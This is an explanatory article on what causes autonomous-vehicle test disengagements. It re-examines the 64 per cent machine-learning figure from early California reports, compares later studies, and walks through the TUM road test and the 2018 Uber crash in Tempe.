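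Other researchers categorised the first year's reports differently. Dixit and colleagues kept road users, weather and construction zones separate from system failures, and counted a traffic light that the car failed to detect as a problem of road infrastructure. Their most common cause was system failure, which included hardware and software. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) groups missed vehicles, failed route planning and watchdog errors under software, its leading cause. These findings are compatible with the 64 per cent figure, because the leading cause depends heavily on where researchers draw the boundaries between categories. Neither study isolates machine learning.

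### Faults the category may have missed

Some of the researchers' choices could have made the figure too low. In their introduction, they attribute the 64 per cent to problems in the machine-learning system or "untimely decisions" by it. But they put most signs of delay in the System category, including overloaded processors, overloaded network links and watchdog errors. A neural network that runs too slowly on the car's computer could produce any of these. The researchers would then have recorded a computer fault, even though the learned model was part of the problem. They also don't estimate how many disengagements were due to delay.

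Tesla's entries are another possible omission. CloudTweaks (2017), a technology site, published a table that lists the cause of Tesla's disengagements as "invalid planner or follower output". In the researchers' diagram, the follower is the part that guides the car along the planner's chosen path. An invalid output could be a bad plan, which would belong in ML/Design, or a software error, which would belong in System. Leaving these entries unclassified was defensible, but leaving Tesla's 182 disengagements out of the total raised the published share by making the denominator smaller.

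Mercedes-Benz could matter more, because it had almost as many disengagements as the four classified companies combined. If its drivers were uncomfortable because the car braked late or followed too closely, many of those cases would belong under planning and control. Classifying all of Mercedes-Benz's entries could therefore raise the share.

Waymo's unreported disengagements are harder to assess. Waymo stated that its cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year and that the vast majority of these events were routine. They included takeovers by the safety driver and handovers by the computer after minor anomalies. Counting the unreported disengagements could move the share in either direction.

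The next table shows how much each choice changes the result. All the figures are calculated from the paper's tables, and the third row also uses Waymo's own list of causes.

| Calculation | Machine-learning faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies, as in the study | 921 of 1,431 | 64% |
| Without Volkswagen | 913 of 1,171 | 78% |
| Waymo's 57 external causes moved out of the category | 864 of 1,431 | 60% |
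| Perception faults only | 610 of 1,431 | 43% |
| Tesla included, with its unclassified entries left as unknown | 921 of 1,613 | 57% |
| Tesla included, with those entries counted as planning faults | 1,100 of 1,613 | 68% |
| Volkswagen's system faults all counted as slow learned components | 1,137 of 1,431 | 79% |

The last row is an implausible extreme, and so is the 43 per cent, which assumes that no planner contained any machine learning. But even the moderate alternatives differ from the published figure by several percentage points, so "roughly half to three quarters" would be a fairer summary of the classified records than 64 per cent.

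### Where the paper and its data disagree

In their table, Banerjee and colleagues list 64 per cent of Waymo's faults as ML/Design and 36 per cent as System. Yet they write that Waymo, unlike other manufacturers, reported a significantly higher percentage of system faults than of machine-learning and design faults. They may have meant that Waymo's share of system faults was higher than other companies' shares. It was higher than Delphi's 12 per cent and Nissan's 14 per cent, but lower than Volkswagen's 83 per cent.

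The mistake matters because the researchers use it to explain Waymo's success, suggesting that extensive road testing had allowed the company to eliminate many perception and control faults. Waymo probably did reduce such faults, but the evidence is their rate per mile rather than their share of disengagements. By the study's classification, Waymo had 222 machine-learning and design faults in the first year and 73 in the second, although it drove about 50 per cent more miles. The rate fell from 0.52 to 0.11 per 1,000 miles, while the share fell only from 65 to 59 per cent.

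In 2017, the share was back at 65 per cent. The Robot Report lists the causes of Waymo's 63 disengagements that year, and 41 of them would count as ML/Design under the same rule. A company's learned components can therefore become much more reliable while their share of disengagements stays about the same, provided its other faults decline at a similar pace. The Robot Report classes 98.4 per cent of the 63 as technology failures, because it excludes only the one caused by a reckless road user.

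The study's figure for Waymo's automatic disengagements is also hard to reconcile with the companies' reports. The researchers classify half of Waymo's disengagements over the two years as automatic, or about 233, but Google reported 272 automatic disengagements in the first year alone, according to ITS International. This discrepancy does not affect the 64 per cent, but it is a reason not to trust the study's percentages to the nearest point.

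### What the figure supports

The researchers acknowledged several weaknesses, including underreporting and test conditions that varied between companies. The keyword method could have produced systematic errors, and the researchers knew of no other public dataset they could use to check their results. They called for replication. Their list of threats to validity omits the companies missing from the table of causes, arguably the most serious problem for the headline figure.

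Later writers have tended to repeat the figure without these limits. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), for example, attributes 64 per cent of "all disengagements" to machine learning and decision control.

In tests of prototypes in California between 2014 and 2016, faults in perception and decision-making outnumbered computer faults at three of the four companies whose explanations the researchers could classify. The prototypes relied on safety drivers, so the 64 per cent figure cannot explain why driverless taxis stop.

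The figure of 64 per cent does not describe current test fleets. The data end in November 2016, and the mix of causes has probably changed. Banerjee and colleagues found about twice as many perception faults as planning and control faults, but *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which analyses the 2023 reports, attributes 1,926 of the 3,566 disengagements in its largest group to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan.

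## What later studies found about the causes

Other researchers have since classified the causes of disengagements in the Californian reports, using newer data and different methods. Their results vary widely. Perception, for instance, accounts for 21 per cent of disengagements in one study and 10 per cent in another. Nearly all of these studies relied on the companies' written explanations, as Banerjee and colleagues had. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) instead ran a road test in Germany and used the car's own logs to work out why each disengagement had happened.

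### The first four years of reports

In *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader analysed what triggered the disengagements that companies had reported up to January 2017. They also criticised the regulation because its wording and structure made the data harder to interpret. Later researchers have repeated that complaint.

Lv and colleagues used only the first year's reports, which contain 2,769 disengagements from six companies. At Google, software problems caused more than 80 per cent of the automatic disengagements and more than 75 per cent of the manual ones, but the study's software category is too broad for these figures to be compared with the 64 per cent.

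Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, covered a longer period, from September 2014 to November 2018. They sorted the causes into five groups. Zhang (2021), in a thesis on the same reports, explains that they also studied who had started each disengagement, using logistic regression, which estimates how different circumstances change the odds of an outcome. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements in that period, but Boggs and colleagues classified only 5,731 of them, less than 4 per cent. Most of the rest came from two companies that had described every human takeover with the same phrase, "operator takeover".

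Of the disengagements kept in the later study, 35 per cent were due to planning, 26 per cent to hardware and software, 21 per cent to perception, 12 per cent to the environment and other road users, and 7 per cent to control. Planning, perception and control add up to 63 per cent, almost exactly the figure that Banerjee and colleagues had reached. The two figures are neither fully independent nor directly comparable, because the datasets overlap by more than two years and the categories differ. Banerjee and colleagues also counted external causes, and including them here would raise the later study's share to 75 per cent.

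### Reports from 2018 to 2023

Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, classified many more events, 39,273 from the reports for 2018 to 2022. The largest class, at 39 per cent, is "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues had discarded some 147,000 reports because of the same phrase, which describes what the driver did but not why. Without this class, perception's share rises from 10 to 16 per cent, and the combined share of perception, planning and control from 43 to 70 per cent.

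The most detailed breakdown comes from Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Companies had filed 14,778 disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023, but they reused stock phrases so often that the reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions. The researchers assigned each description to a category and counted how often it occurred. Prediction accounted for 24 per cent, planning for 21, perception and "system" (hardware and software) for 17 each, control for 11 and localization, the car's estimate of its own position, for 9. The researchers warned that the descriptions generally identify the function that fell short rather than the root cause.

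Khan and colleagues also summarise an analysis of just over 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports that separated faults from insufficiencies, a distinction used in safety engineering. A fault is a breakdown in hardware or software. An insufficiency means that the system ran as built but its specification or performance wasn't good enough, as when a neural network misses a cyclist. Insufficiencies caused 69 per cent of the disengagements and faults 14 per cent. In another 8 per cent the system had correctly handed over without any hazard, and the rest were unclear. Most errors by learned models are insufficiencies, but the category also includes badly written rules, such as one about yielding. On the narrow reading of California's 2026 rules, companies could leave most insufficiencies out of their reports.

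In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tyler Ward used algorithms to categorise 6,584 reports from 2023. He reduced them to 312 distinct descriptions and applied a topic model, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of themes and each theme as a mixture of words. A clustering algorithm then sorted descriptions with similar mixtures into eight clusters, and Ward named each one based on its most common words. About 54 per cent of the reports fell into a cluster he called "safety protocol deviations", meaning that the car had departed from the safe behaviour expected of it. Nearly any driving error would fit that description. Ward found the 1,926 incorrect predictions only when he examined this cluster separately.

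The clusters probably reflect the wording of the reports more than the causes. In the cluster Ward named "complex navigation difficulties", the words "pedal", "pressed" and "velocity", which describe how the driver took over, occur 76 times each. Ward also observed that each company generally had its own template, so the algorithm may partly have sorted the reports by company.

Newer language models can sort such texts more accurately. When Khan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro labelled examples from 2022, it chose the same category as the human researchers for 95 per cent of the 2023 reports. Repeated descriptions raised that score considerably, and when each distinct description was counted once, agreement was between 74 and 78 per cent. Both figures measure agreement with people who had read the same few words, and no model can recover a cause that the company left out.

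In *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, Skokan and Mareček (2025) found that reported disengagements had declined even as the cars drove further, but warned that inconsistent reporting made companies hard to compare. According to Seegert and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2025) sorted the causes of disengagements into technological, environmental and human factors, and Ansarinejad and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract information from descriptions of disengagements.

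The table gives shares in per cent. Dashes mark studies whose categories do not fit the columns.

| Study | Period | Events classified | Perception | Prediction, planning and control | Hardware and software | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2014–2016 | 1,431 | 43 | 22 | 33 | Unknown 3 |
| Lv and colleagues | 2014–2015 | 2,769 | – | – | – | Software in the broad sense: over 75 at Google |
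| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 | 21 | 42 | 26 | Environment and other road users 12 |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 39,273 | 10 | 33 | 2 | Operator takeover 39, environment and other road users 16 |
| Analysis summarised by Khan and colleagues | 2021 | Over 2,500 | – | – | – | Insufficiencies 69, faults 14, unclear 9, correct handover 8 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 14,617 | 17 | 56 | 17 | Localization 9, outside causes 1 |
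| Ward | 2023 | 6,584 | – | – | – | "Safety protocol" cluster 54, seven other clusters 46 |
| Seegert and colleagues | 2025 | 30 | 40 | 27 | 10 | Needless intervention 20, localization 3 |

### Why the shares differ

Much of the variation comes from how the studies categorise faults. Boggs and colleagues treat an unwanted manoeuvre as a planning fault, while Khan and colleagues list a "maneuver issue" under control. In 2016, "unwanted manoeuvre of the vehicle" was one of Waymo's most common stock phrases. If Waymo was still using similar wording in 2022, that would explain why Khan and colleagues attribute more than half of Waymo's disengagements to control.

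The boundaries between categories matter even more when estimating machine learning's total share of disengagements. In the data for 2022 and 2023, perception and prediction, the two stages that are nearly always learned, account for 41 per cent. Adding planning raises the share to 62 per cent, and using Banerjee and colleagues' broad category would raise it to about 83 per cent.

The mix of companies has an equally large effect. Apple filed 73 per cent of the reports for 2022 and 49 per cent of those for 2023. Khan and colleagues give Apple's causes separately. Multiplying the shares for prediction by Apple's report totals suggests that its cars accounted for about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction faults in the two years. Without Apple, prediction's share falls from 24 per cent, the largest of any cause, to about 2 per cent. Nearly all of the incorrect predictions that Ward found must also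 have come from Apple, so they are poor evidence that prediction has become the weak point of self-driving cars in general.

Even Apple's figures are hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of its disengagements due to planning fell from 32 to 8 per cent, while the share due to prediction rose from 25 to 60 per cent. New software could have caused this shift, but so could new prompts for the safety drivers who write the descriptions of disengagements. Khan and colleagues noticed that some companies had changed these prompts. The mix of causes was also quite different at other companies. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, hardware and software accounted for at least 90 per cent of disengagements in both years.

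Each cause's share also depends on whether researchers count reports or distinct descriptions. Bosch was new to the reports in 2023 and contributed 137 distinct descriptions, almost half of that year's total, most of them about control. Control therefore made up 28 per cent of the distinct descriptions for 2023 but only 17 per cent of the reports. Prediction made up 11 per cent of the descriptions but 30 per cent of the reports, because Apple had used a few phrases very often.

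Finally, the causes depend on whether the system or the driver starts the disengagement. A system can hand over only when it detects a problem, and it is more likely to detect a lost sensor connection than a pedestrian it has missed. Boggs and colleagues found that system-initiated disengagements were mostly due to planning or to hardware and software. If a company sets its system to hand over at the slightest anomaly, technical faults will make up a larger share of its reports, even if the system's perception has not improved.

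In the first reports, Google's system started four out of five of the company's disengagements, but in 2022 and 2023, drivers started 86 per cent of disengagements across all companies. Drivers often start a disengagement because the system has made an error. According to DEKRA's *many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, a summary of research by the German vehicle-inspection company, drivers started more than 80 per cent of disengagements, but about 75 per cent resulted from system errors.

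Despite these differences, faults in perception, prediction, planning and control together outnumber hardware and software faults in every study in the table with comparable categories, usually by a wide margin. Test cars have misjudged traffic more often than they have broken down. However, this finding covers driving software as a whole, including the parts written by hand as well as those that use machine learning.

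### A road test with access to the logs

Seegert and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), avoided some of these problems by testing Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. They installed it in a Volkswagen van that they had equipped with cameras and lidar, and adapted it for faster roads. They retrained the neural network that detects objects in lidar data and trained a classifier to recognise green-arrow traffic signals.

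Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km. The route included city streets, a rural road, a highway and 13 traffic lights. A safety driver and a software operator took part in every ride, and a remote operator could also guide the van or disengage the system. The van covered 236 km in automated mode in a little over six hours.

The researchers counted a disengagement whenever the safety driver or the remote operator took unplanned manual control to change the van's speed or path. They excluded problems that occurred before the system was engaged and two whole rides on which they knew the lidar detection wasn't working. Leaving out those rides may have lowered the count of technical faults.

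The TUM van, a research prototype, had 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km. Waymo's test cars averaged about 31,000 km per disengagement in California in 2025, though under a different definition of the term. An expert reviewed the recording of each of the van's disengagements, including the main inputs and outputs of every module, traced the chain of causes and chose a primary one. The primary causes were 12 perception faults, 8 planning faults, 6 unnecessary interventions by the safety driver, 3 hardware faults and 1 localization fault.

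People started all 30 disengagements, but 24 had a cause in the vehicle or its software. A company could have described each one as an "operator takeover" in the Californian reports.

Perception and planning together account for 20 of the 30 events, or 67 per cent, close to the 64 per cent that Banerjee and colleagues found. With so few events, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 49 to 81 per cent. That range is probably too narrow, because it assumes independent events and the van kept returning to the same places. Six of the eight planning faults happened on the final stretch of the route, where stationary vehicles blocked the lane. The similarity also depends on counting the needless interventions, a category Banerjee and colleagues didn't have. Without them, the share is 20 of 24, or 83 per cent.

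The van's planner was probably hand-written, which is another reason not to treat the TUM result as confirmation. Seegert and colleagues describe training two parts of the perception system but no part of the planner, which they present as a set of modules with fixed tasks, such as steering around an obstacle at the edge of the lane. The planning faults arose in situations that these modules could not handle adequately. As a remedy, the researchers suggest models with a broader understanding of the scene, which would probably mean more machine learning.

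If the planner was hand-written, only the 12 perception faults can count as machine-learning errors. They make up 40 per cent of the events, with an interval from about 25 to 58 per cent.

Seegert and colleagues write that their shares for perception and planning roughly agree with earlier field tests, but the agreement is loose. Their perception share, 40 per cent, is about twice that of Boggs and colleagues and four times that of Kohanpour and colleagues. Both earlier studies found more planning faults than perception faults.

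### Five levels of criticality

A cause alone doesn't show how serious an event was, so Seegert and colleagues also gave each disengagement one of five levels of criticality:

- A critical safety failure would very probably have led to an accident if nobody had intervened.
- In a precautionary disengagement, the system misbehaved for a limited time but would probably have recovered without help.
- In a regulatory violation, the person intervened only to stop the van from breaking a traffic rule, and there was no immediate physical danger.
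- In an operational deadlock, the van had stopped safely but could not plan a way to continue.
- In a false positive intervention, the driver acted out of caution or discomfort although the system was operating safely and legally.

Based on the researchers' case descriptions, eight of the disengagements were deadlocks, six were false positives and three were regulatory violations. More than half therefore involved no immediate danger. It is doubtful whether a company would have had to report the deadlocks under California's old rules, since a van that has stopped safely may not need a driver to take control for safety reasons.

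The same cause can lead to events of very different severity, which a table of causes would not show. In all three hardware faults, the driving software lost its connection to the vehicle. This happened twice while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. The third time, the van was waiting at a traffic light and could not move off.

The levels depend on judgement because the reviewer had to distinguish critical failures from precautionary disengagements by estimating what would have happened without the intervention. The researchers acknowledge this subjectivity and suggest adding objective measures, such as the time left before a collision.

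### What a sound attribution needs

The first requirement is a log that records, with precise times, what each component received and produced. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for systems with machine learning, give the example of a disengagement that a company attributes to incorrect route planning. The planning software may have failed, or it may have worked correctly with inaccurate sensor data. The Californian reports cannot show which happened, but the test car's logs could. Precise times would also help distinguish wrong decisions from late ones.

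Logs are not always enough to establish a cause. On one TUM ride, the van's estimate of its position drifted by about two metres on the highway. Seegert and colleagues could not tell whether the measurements were wrong or the software had processed them badly, though they suspected the satellite positioning. The recordings also did not capture what the safety driver had been thinking, so the team recommends short notes or interviews after each event.

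Engineers also need to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, as Google did for its first reports. The result depends on how the simulated people and vehicles react when the car behaves differently than it did on the road. Companies should keep every event and use the simulation result to label it. Waymo, according to Khan and colleagues, disregarded the cases that the simulation showed to be harmless.

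Disengagements with several causes are the hardest to classify. Suppose that, of ten disengagements in a log, four involved only a perception fault, three involved only a planning fault, and three began with a perception fault that a planning fault then made worse. Researchers would attribute seven of the ten to perception if they blamed the earliest fault in each event, but six to planning if they blamed the last.

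A different choice could have reversed the ranking of prediction and planning for 2023. Ward describes the 1,926 events as incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Khan and colleagues evidently counted them under prediction, which has 1,980 events for that year, or 31 per cent of the total, while planning has 8 per cent. If they had counted the 1,926 events under planning, the last fault in the chain, planning would have had 38 per cent and prediction less than 1 per cent.

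A fairer rule is to test each suspected fault separately. In a replay, engineers can replace one component's output with the correct one and let the rest of the system respond. If the car behaves safely once it has the pedestrian's true position, the perception fault was necessary for the event. If correcting the plan alone would also have prevented the event, the record should list both faults, even though the shares attributed to each cause will then add up to more than 100 per cent. The method works only on systems with separate stages, so it may not be possible with a single-model system such as Openpilot.

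## How a perception or planning error leads to a shutdown

When one stage of a driving system makes a mistake, its output usually looks normal to the next stage. The mistake often first shows in how the car moves, and a person is often the first to notice. Seegert and colleagues explain that people started every disengagement in the TUM road test because the software could not detect when it was operating outside its limits.

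### A tracked object disappears

The perception stage maintains a list of the objects around the car. A detector finds objects in each lidar scan or camera image, and a tracker links them to their earlier positions to work out their speed and direction. If the detector misses an object for long enough, the tracker removes it from the list. The planner relies on this list, so it treats a lane with no listed objects as free.

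Eight of the TUM disengagements began with a lost object, the most common perception failure in the test. In one case, a bus ahead of the van disappeared from the object list, and the planner commanded the van to accelerate into the space the bus still occupied. The command would have been correct if the bus had not been there. Only a human could notice the error, so the disengagement was manual.

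In a driverless car, this error would cause a shutdown only if a separate safeguard, such as an independent emergency brake, detected the bus. Without such a safeguard, the car would probably hit the bus.

After the software has lost track of some objects, the safety driver may also take over when it is working. Five of the six needless interventions in the test happened as the van approached an object that it had detected. Seegert and colleagues suspect that the driver doubted the van's perception, which would be reasonable for a driver who had seen the van accelerate towards a bus.

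### Misread traffic lights

The van's traffic-light classifier identifies a signal's state from a camera image. Three times it classified a red light as green or off, and a person had to stop the van from breaking the law. Once it failed to detect a green light, and the van stayed at the line until someone took over.

A driverless car that misreads a red light drives into the junction, possibly in front of crossing traffic, and does not shut down unless something else stops it. If it misses a green light, it stays stopped, blocks the lane and may need outside help.

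Private owners report similar behaviour. By December 2025, the federal road-safety regulator was investigating 62 complaints about Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). The agency had collected dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Many drivers involved in accidents said the car had given no warning. These complaints don't show whether the software misread the signal or read it correctly and planned badly.

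### How small error rates add up

The TUM van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7 per cent. But a full trip included 13 lights. If every light carried the same risk and the failures were independent, about 15 per cent of trips would include at least one failure. To get that below 1 per cent, the van could fail at no more than about one light in 1,300.

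Four failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.3 to 3.2 per cent per light, which corresponds to a failure on between 4 and 35 per cent of trips.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, starting with the individual camera images. Seegert and colleagues estimate that the classifier was wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of images, and that a few wrong images in a row were enough to cause a disengagement. Suppose the van takes 100 images of each light, 1 per cent are wrong and three consecutive errors cause a failure. If the errors were independent, the van would fail at about one light in 10,000, but it failed at one in 79. The errors therefore probably came in runs, as they would if low sun spoiled every image for a second or two.

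Shared conditions of this kind are a concern for other systems too. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the federal regulator is examining nine crashes in an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

Failures can also cluster by place. Suppose one awkwardly placed light caused all four failures, each on a different trip. About 15 per cent of the van's 26 trips would still have had a failure, but the average of 98.7 per cent would be of little use for predicting performance on another route, which might have no such light or several.

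If the failures had clustered by trip instead, with a dirty lens causing all four on one ride, only 4 per cent of trips would have been affected. The TUM disengagements as a whole do not show this pattern. Six of the 26 rides had none, compared with about eight if the disengagements had been scattered at random, and no ride had more than three. On this route, disengagements probably depended more on the place than on the day.

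### A road user appears too late

A perception system can correctly detect everything in view and still leave the planner without the information it needs. This happened twice in the TUM test. Seegert and colleagues describe one case, in which the van was turning left across oncoming traffic while a bus hid an approaching car that had right of way. By the time the sensors detected the car, the van could no longer brake in time, so the safety driver intervened.

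The researchers classified this as a planning fault because the perception output was correct for what the sensors could see. A careful human driver would have allowed for a car behind the bus, but the van's planner could not. Autoware has a module for hidden road users, but it covers only pedestrians. Its intersection module was also inadequate in these situations, and the team had switched off both modules.

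One remedy is to edge forward until the sensors have a clear view, but this can confuse other drivers. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype in Mountain View that stopped before a right turn, then moved forward so that its perception system could assess the crossing traffic. The driver behind thought the car was completing the turn, drove on and hit it. The disengagement report listed the cause as "a recklessly behaving road user".

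### What half a second costs

At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres per second, so a half-second delay in braking adds about 7 metres to the stopping distance. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Under hard braking, at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so the delay increases the total distance by about half.

The effect on a collision is larger than one might expect from those numbers, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The final column of this table shows the impact speed for a car that could have stopped just short of a pedestrian but begins to brake half a second late.

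| Speed | Distance covered in half a second | Braking distance at 7 m/s² | Impact speed after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 27 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 35 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 9.7 m | 27.0 m | 42 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 55.1 m | 50 km/h |

At low speeds, the car can cover nearly the whole braking distance during the delay. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes late has hardly begun to slow down when it reaches the pedestrian.

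Slow planning is one source of delay. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) describes a classical parking planner that needed so much computation to find a path to a distant space that it could not update its view of the surroundings often enough. It therefore planned with old information. In a car park this may only spoil the manoeuvre, but on a city street a car could travel several metres during a similar lag.

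### A harmless object looks like an obstacle

When a plastic bag blows across the road, the perception stage may misclassify it as a solid object. If the prediction stage then places the object in the car's path, the planner makes the car brake. A safety driver who notices the sudden slowing may take over to get the car moving again, which would be a manual disengagement. A driverless car may stop and, if it keeps tracking the false obstacle, stay stopped until someone intervenes remotely.

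The main danger of needless braking is a rear-end collision. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Nobody has published how many of those collisions followed needless braking, and some would have happened with a human driving too.

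A developer can reduce false alarms by making the software wait for confirmation before it brakes hard. But the software then also waits when the obstacle is real, as it was in Tempe.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 with one safety driver, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. Its final report is probably the fullest public account of an untimely decision by a driving system.

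Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its previously detected positions (its tracking history). It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it classed as "other", and treated them as stationary. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

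The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
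| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
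| 0.02 | – | Safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The car first detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. For more than four seconds, the software had measurements of an object crossing the road but did not predict that it would enter the car's path.

Uber's rule for emergencies then applied, covering situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. The software held back its braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If braking within those limits still could not prevent the collision when the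 pause ended, the software would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact.

The recorded speeds suggest that without the pause, but with the same limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63 km/h. At the start of the emergency, it was travelling at about 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from her. It needed almost 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber permitted, so it could not have avoided her within Uber's limits. Braking that hard from the first instant would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but at the permitted build-up of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force.

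The one-second pause therefore probably did less harm than the four seconds of bad predictions before it. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software, which kept an object's tracking history when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software included several other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

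The safety driver was supposed to catch such failures, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. In the simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

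The shutdown was a manual disengagement 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber's software could disengage automatically after a sensor error or a problem with data recording, but it did not treat repeated changes in an object's classification as a fault. Earlier in the same trip, the system had alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and the driver had taken control three seconds later.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to lessen the impact when a collision was unavoidable, and raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

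### The planner waits for ever

The TUM van got stuck behind stationary vehicles six times because Autoware's avoidance module, built for obstacles at the edge of the lane, could not reliably determine whether to go around a vehicle in the lane itself.

An autonomous vehicle should wait behind a queue at a traffic light but not behind a parked delivery van. In both cases, its planner receives the position of a vehicle and a speed of zero. A human driver would check the other vehicle's brake lights and hazard lights, or look for someone unloading parcels. Seegert and colleagues suggest using such clues but expect hand-written rules for them to be very complex. A simple time limit on waiting would not solve the problem. With a short limit, the autonomous vehicle would sometimes pull out around a queue, and with a long one, it would block the road while it waited behind a parked van.

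In a deadlock, the software reports no fault because waiting is a valid plan. People notice the deadlock only because the vehicle doesn't move. During the test, a remote operator took control to resolve five deadlocks. In California, such a deadlock in a driverless car would count as an immobilization.

A car can wait too long even when its planner is working correctly. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a car running the Apollo driving system that stayed behind an almost stationary vehicle, although it had room to overtake. The prediction module had forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way, so the planner responded correctly by waiting.

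The fault was an ordinary programming error in a hand-written filter within the prediction module, which had more than 29,000 lines of code. The filter was meant to make the car less cautious by keeping the predicted paths of nearby vehicles in their lanes. A badly written condition made it remove valid paths that the module had rated as highly likely, and later steps chose a wrong path from those that remained. Someone watching the car would probably have blamed planning, and a researcher who knew that the forecast was wrong might have blamed machine learning, since prediction is usually learned.

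### Errors in end-to-end systems

Zheng and colleagues built a tool that searches for such errors by comparing recordings of a failure with the design documents and source code. On real bugs in Apollo, it scored 77.8 per cent on a measure of whether the faulty code was among its top five suggestions. The tool depends on the messages between modules, which show where a wrong value first appeared.

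An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. It may not produce a list of detected objects, but it can still make the car accelerate towards a bus and force the safety driver to take over. Engineers then have the camera images and the bad plan, but the only steps between them are the network's internal calculations. Some end-to-end models also output a list of detected objects, but the bus's presence on that list does not prove that the model used the detection to produce the plan.

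A single product can shift from separate modules to one deep-learning model. In 2019, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha) described the driver-assistance system Openpilot as having fairly standard modules for perception, planning and control. In 2025, *MoDitector* classed Openpilot as a single deep-learning model.

Norden and colleagues tested Openpilot in simulation without examining its internal workings and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles in motorway scenarios. They argued that adding up the results of separate component tests does not give the risk of the whole system. Their method works equally well for modular and end-to-end designs, but on its own it measures how often a system fails and does not identify the faulty part.

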